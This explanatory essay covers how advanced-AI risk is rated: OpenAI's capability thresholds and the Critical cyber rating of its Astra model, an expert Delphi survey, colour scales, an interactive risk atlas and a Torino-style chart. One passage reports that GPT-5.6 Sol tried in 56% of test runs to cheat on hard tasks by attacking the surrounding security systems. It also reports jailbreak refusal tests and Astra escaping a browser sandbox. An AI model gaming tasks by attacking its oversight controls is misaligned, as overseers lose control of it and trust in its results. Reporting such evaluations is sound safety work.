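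## Capability levels, probability estimates and risk maps for advanced AI

Raters can assign a severity level to an AI incident only after it happens. To warn people earlier, AI developers rate what their models can do, survey researchers ask experts how probable a catastrophe is, and designers draw maps of the risks that anyone can explore.

### What sets a capability level

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in an AI system at which its developer has said it will add safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two such levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas.

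| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps someone with basic training make a known weapon | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new one, or makes a weapon without human help if given the equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack |
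| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research |

OpenAI tracks an area only if AI could cause severe harm there, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to repair, which excludes slow damage that can be repaired. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in 2025 because it did not meet the criteria, so a model with no High rating could still be very good at manipulating voters.

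Before OpenAI releases a model rated High, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model rated Critical needs such safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards strict enough for that level.

To set a level, staff first run automated tests. Certain scores, chosen in advance, indicate that a model may have crossed a threshold. Staff can then ask experts to investigate further. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders accept or reject under the oversight of a board committee. The test scores alone do not determine the level, so two careful groups could choose different levels from the same results.

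OpenAI removed the framework's "low" and "medium" levels because they played no part in its decisions, so the lowest level the public hears about is "high".

These levels rate ability rather than risk, much as a toxicity rating describes how poisonous a chemical is but not the chance that anyone will swallow it. Safeguards can make harm less likely, but a Critical model remains Critical however well OpenAI guards it. Asteroid 2024 YR4 dropped from level 3 to level 0 on the Torino scale within a month because new observations ruled out an impact. A model's level is unlikely to drop this way, because OpenAI treats test results as a lower bound on what people may later get the model to do.

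The safeguards required at a given level can also change. If another developer releases an equally capable model without comparable protection, OpenAI may relax its requirements, so "Critical" could come to mean weaker protection than before. OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk and announce it, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's.

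### How Astra became Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It had rated earlier models High. OpenAI thus told people early how bad the final rating might be. In the first days at Fukushima, by contrast, the Japanese authorities gave the accident a provisional level 4 and did not say that it might turn out to be level 7.

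On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and gained full control of a well-defended operating system.

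This is strong evidence of ability, but the first definition of Critical requires a model to do such things in "many" critical systems, and the published examples concern browser software and one operating system. OpenAI may have broader evidence, and Astra might also qualify under the second definition, which covers new kinds of attack. Outsiders can't check either from the announcement, which attributes the rating to the investigation as a whole.

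The announcement also includes test results that are more informative about the risk than the level is. Astra has the more alarming level but behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol in two tests. When testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. In the other test, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

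OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but initially gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced hacking abilities. Most users therefore have a more restricted model than the one the rating describes.

### "Critical" in the news

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, explains in plain language that Astra, given "the right tools and access", can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) keeps the condition about tools and access, describes the level as a capability threshold and makes clear that OpenAI assigned the rating itself.

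OpenAI rated Astra's cybersecurity ability as Critical but claimed that its safeguards had sufficiently minimised the risk. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported instead that OpenAI had found Astra to be a "critical" cybersecurity risk, the first from any model. Readers of the article could reasonably have wondered why a company would release a product it considered a critical risk.

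The word "critical" is easy to read this way. Doctors describe patients close to death as critical, and security specialists use the same word for the worst software flaws. OpenAI also uses it in its definition to describe the systems under attack, such as those that keep essential services running. A reporter with only one sentence for the term has to choose among these meanings. The two articles show how easily the press can confuse ability with risk, though they are too few to show how often it did.

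The timing of the announcements could also mislead people. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) discusses the Hugging Face break-in and Astra's possible rating together as signs of growing danger. Astra had no part in the break-in, and OpenAI said so more than once, but people who heard both stories in the same month may have connected them.

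Critical is also the top level, so OpenAI cannot give a more dangerous successor a higher one. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company is holding back a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, until the model meets OpenAI's safety standards. That version is presumably Critical as well, so the level does not show why OpenAI released the earlier model and held back the later one. Similarly, Chernobyl and Fukushima share the top INES level.

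### The developer as rater

OpenAI has reasons to rate its models too low, since a higher level brings delays and costs. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI also has a reason to rate its models too high, because a Critical rating advertises how capable a model is.

Under INES, a nuclear plant's operator proposes a level and a regulator is supposed to agree to it. OpenAI's framework provides for outside testing in some cases, but the company's leaders decide whether to accept the result. The Safety Advisory Group that advises them is also internal. The company's preparedness team assessed catastrophic risks from its models. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded this team in July 2026, but OpenAI insists that it still exists (Constantin, 2026,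 *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Other developers' policies have similar gaps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Seven of the twelve got no points for internal audits.

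The scores measure what companies have written down, so a careful company with a short document would score badly. They also depend on the researchers' choice of criteria. But a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks probably work better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation if the framework consists mostly of promises to use good judgement.

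### What 272 experts estimated

Capability levels leave out how likely a disaster is. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the expert survey whose severity anchors appeared in the discussion of AI incidents, used the Delphi method to estimate this likelihood. In this method, experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own answers. The survey ran three rounds between September and November 2025. It began with 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of the experts completed every round.

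Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so each of the 24 risks had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 points among the five severity levels, based on how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this once assuming companies and governments would carry on as usual, and once assuming practical, cost-effective safeguards.

These were the five risks with the highest average severity:

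| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Competition between developers | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

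The average severity is hard to interpret because the levels form an ordinal scale. Suppose experts are sure that one risk will cause level 3 harm (1 to 99 deaths), and give another an even chance of level 1 (no serious injuries) or level 5 (over a million deaths). Both average 3, but only the second could kill over a million people. The chance of catastrophe avoids this problem and separates the risks much better.

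The survey's result is easy to misread because a loss of $100 billion counts as a catastrophe even if nobody dies. That is roughly a thousandth of the world's yearly output, so experts who expected expensive cyberattacks could give a high probability without expecting many deaths. The survey did not record which kind of harm they expected.

The combined chance of catastrophe from the 18 risks that each had at least a 10% chance under business as usual depends on how the risks are related. If each had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). If the same event would set off all 18, the chance would be 10%. The experts did not estimate the combined chance, and the risks are probably related, since a dangerous capability could lead directly to a cyberattack.

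Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures, from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for disasters that kill at least 800 million people. It is unclear from these numbers how much of the gap comes from the definition and how much from real disagreement. The Delphi researchers acknowledge that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasts do. Some of their experts volunteered through a public form, which may have attracted people who were already worried.

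### From white to red

The proposed colour scale for extinction risks is based on the chance of extinction over 100 years, which the Delphi survey did not estimate. Other published estimates can be matched to colours using the scale's table.

| View of extinction from AI | Colour |
|---|---|
| "Impossible" | White |
| Roughly 3% this century, from a forecasting tournament | Orange |
| About 10%, the figure an interviewer put to Daniel Holz of the Bulletin | Border of orange and red |
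| "Inevitable" | Red |

Turchin and Denkenberger reported the two extreme views when they proposed the scale. The estimates range from a colour that requires no action to one that requires rationing and strict regulation. A government that asked experts for a colour could therefore get almost any answer, depending on whom it asked.

Ratings are more stable in the middle of the range. If the yearly risk is steady, 3% by 2100 comes to about 4% over a full century, which is still orange. An estimate thirty times lower than 3% would also be orange, at the lower edge. Moderate experts can therefore disagree a good deal and still arrive at the same rating, which is useful if they all support the same measures but misleading otherwise.

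The public may be more pessimistic about AI risks than experts are. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, asked 120 AI researchers and 400 registered US voters to rate the likelihood and impact of 18 risks, and plotted the answers on risk matrices. Voters rated both likelihood and impact higher than the researchers did. The two groups agreed more about the order of the risks, since both thought existential risks were less likely than economic or ethical ones but would do more damage.

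The researchers invited 8,000 people who had published at leading conferences, but only 1.5% took part, and opinions may well have shifted since. But if the gap remains, a scale set by experts could reassure many of the people it was meant to warn.

### An atlas of AI uses

In *Atlas of AI Risks*, Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia (2024) designed an interactive map for people without technical training, using facial recognition as the test case. They first asked 40 Americans who were interested in technology to write to regulators in favour of banning or extending particular uses of it. The participants listed 22 uses, 18 risks, 9 ways to reduce the risks and 8 benefits. Asked to choose among three designs, 22 participants preferred a guided story and liked getting the information in small pieces, though some participants worried that a story could be one-sided.

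To widen the range of examples, the designers had a language model generate 138 uses and list the risks and benefits of each. Human reviewers accepted 93% of the risks as realistic, but this figure is less reliable because agreement among the three reviewers of each use was only 0.25 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement.

In the finished Atlas, each use is a dot. Five short sections introduce the technology, highlight everyday uses, and then group the dots according to the EU's AI Act: 10 unacceptable, 66 high-risk and 62 with limited or low risk. Readers can then click on any dot to open a card with a picture, the benefits, the risks and what could reduce those risks.

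The Atlas places two dots close together if their descriptions use similar language, so a dot's position, unlike a location on a flood hazard map, shows neither where harm may occur nor how probable it is. Bogucka and colleagues argue that showing each use as a dot helps people understand the overall probability of risks, but the number of dots depends on how finely the designers divide the uses. Unlocking a phone, which people do billions of times a day, and a rare police operation could each get one dot. When the team extended the Atlas to other kinds of AI, it merged 53 reported incidents with self-driving vehicles into a single dot. A reader who judged the danger by counting dots would be badly wrong, as are people who judge their risk from a hurricane by whether one of the drawn tracks crosses their town.

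For the evaluation, 140 people used either the Atlas or a plainer dashboard modelled on the AI Incident Database.

| Measure | Atlas | Dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that it helped them understand both risks and benefits | 53% | 32% |
| Usability score (0–100) | 68 | 50 |

With 70 people in each group, the 21-point difference in the first row is probably not due to chance, but the true gap could be from about 5 to 37 points. The comparison favoured the Atlas because the designers had built a balance of risks and benefits into it and not into the dashboard. A usability score of 68 is about average for software. People spent longer with the Atlas, which the team took as a sign of interest, though some participants may have needed the time to work out how to use it.

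A more serious weakness is that participants rated their own understanding, and nobody tested whether they could say which uses were most dangerous or how often harm occurred. Participants wrote one email to policymakers before using the tool and another afterwards. Comparing the emails could have shown whether their arguments improved, but the paper's results do not include this comparison. Some people also said the tool was little help to those who already had strong opinions. The Atlas seems to be a pleasant way to learn how people use facial recognition, but it has not been shown to teach them how dangerous those uses are.

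### Filling in a Torino-style chart

To rate an asteroid on the Torino scale, astronomers need a probability, a severity and a chart that turns the two into a level. Some of these components exist for advanced AI.

| Part | Asteroids | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Impact energy | Published anchors for deaths and financial loss, with gaps |
| Likelihood | Calculated from the possible orbits | Expert opinion only |
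| Thresholds | Lines on a published chart | High and Critical, for ability alone |
| Rater | Three teams that check one another | Mostly the developer |
| New evidence | Recalculate the orbit | No agreed rule |

If a panel filled the likelihood gap with the Delphi results and used the Torino scale's 1% threshold, all 24 risks would fall in the same cell. The experts gave each risk at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even with practical safeguards. The chart therefore couldn't rank the risks. It also couldn't show any benefit from the safeguards, although the experts thought the safeguards would nearly halve the chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks.

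Moving the line to 10% separates the risks but makes their classification less reliable. Under business as usual, 18 risks are above the line and 6 are below. False information is above it at 12.8%, but its interval extends below the line, to 8.9%. The Delphi researchers warn that small changes to the severity anchors could push some risks across the line. A reporter would describe such a move as a risk going up or down a level, even if only the anchors had changed.

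The lack of a rule for updating estimates on new evidence is an even bigger problem. Suppose the panel puts the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack at 5% and then learns that a model has reached Critical. Under Bayes's rule, which Shapiro and Cohen used to explain how people respond to terror alerts, how far the estimate should rise depends on how much more likely that news is if an attack is coming than if one is not.

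If the news is twice as likely when an attack is coming as when one isn't, the probability rises from 5% to 9.5%, which is still below the 10% line. If it is ten times as likely, the probability rises to 34%. Astronomers can calculate the equivalent ratio from the errors in their telescopes' measurements. An AI panel would have to guess it, and two honest guesses based on the same news could put the risk on opposite sides of the line.

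Publishing a rating can also change the danger. Astronomers' announcements don't alter an asteroid's orbit, at least until someone tries to deflect it, but a high rating for AI might persuade developers to slow down, which would make the disaster less likely and the rating look exaggerated. The panel would have to state whether its level assumes that people respond, as the Delphi survey did with its two scenarios.

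In late 2026 OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, a more measurable starting point. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI would set these limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Lower perplexity means better predictions. If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three pieces that actually come next, their geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is its reciprocal, 4. On average, the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely options.

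Perplexity is a continuous number, so regulators could use it to track gradual change without waiting for a model to cross a threshold. But it measures general ability rather than danger, and the result depends on the test text and on how a model divides text into pieces. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, and InfoCom adds that outsiders therefore can't verify them. Perplexity could be one axis of a chart, but the panel would still need to know how much the probability of a catastrophe rises as perplexity falls.

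### Is a rough scale better than none?

In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. This is a good reason not to wait for better probabilities. Decision-makers often have only rough and disputed ones, but they can't avoid deciding, because doing nothing is also a choice. For example, disagreement within NASA before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 was a reason to examine the danger. Managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while the agency's engineers put the actual chance at about 1 in 100.

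Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on the risk people might accept from a technology that threatens the whole species. This limit happens to be the border between white and green on the colour scale for extinction risks, so by his standard every colour except white deserves attention. Even the tournaments' lowest figure, a 0.01% chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2030, is a thousand times higher. The experts' disagreement therefore matters much less than it first appears when the question is whether to take the danger seriously.

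Critics can object that this reasoning would let someone block almost any technology by imagining a terrible enough outcome. Price accepts the point in general but replies that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny. He would rely on the experts who raise an alarm to judge whether it is realistic, which is awkward when they are one side of the dispute. His argument also supports only a single line on the chart, between dangers people can ignore and dangers they can't, and not a scale with five or ten levels.

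OpenAI's use of its levels is some evidence that a rough scale can be useful even if it doesn't state how likely the harm is. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections, work that its framework connected to the possible Critical rating. But the Hugging Face break-in happened at about the same time and also led to pauses, so outsiders cannot tell how much difference the rating alone made.

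The case against a public scale is that people would take its level for a measurement. The Delphi researchers describe their figures as a summary of what experts believe rather than of how often such events happen, but a headline such as "AI raised to level 4" would probably omit that caution. The level could also change simply because the panel had new members. A government that wanted to delay action could cite a middling level as a reason to wait for a higher one.

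A panel could reduce the false precision by giving no likelihood until it had a defensible way to calculate one. Its entry for Astra in September 2026 might then read "ability: Critical, rated by the developer; worst plausible harm: catastrophic; likelihood: no agreed estimate". This is accurate and shows who chose the rating, but it leaves out how likely the disaster is, which most people would ask first. Some would conclude that the danger is negligible, and others that the experts are hiding something.
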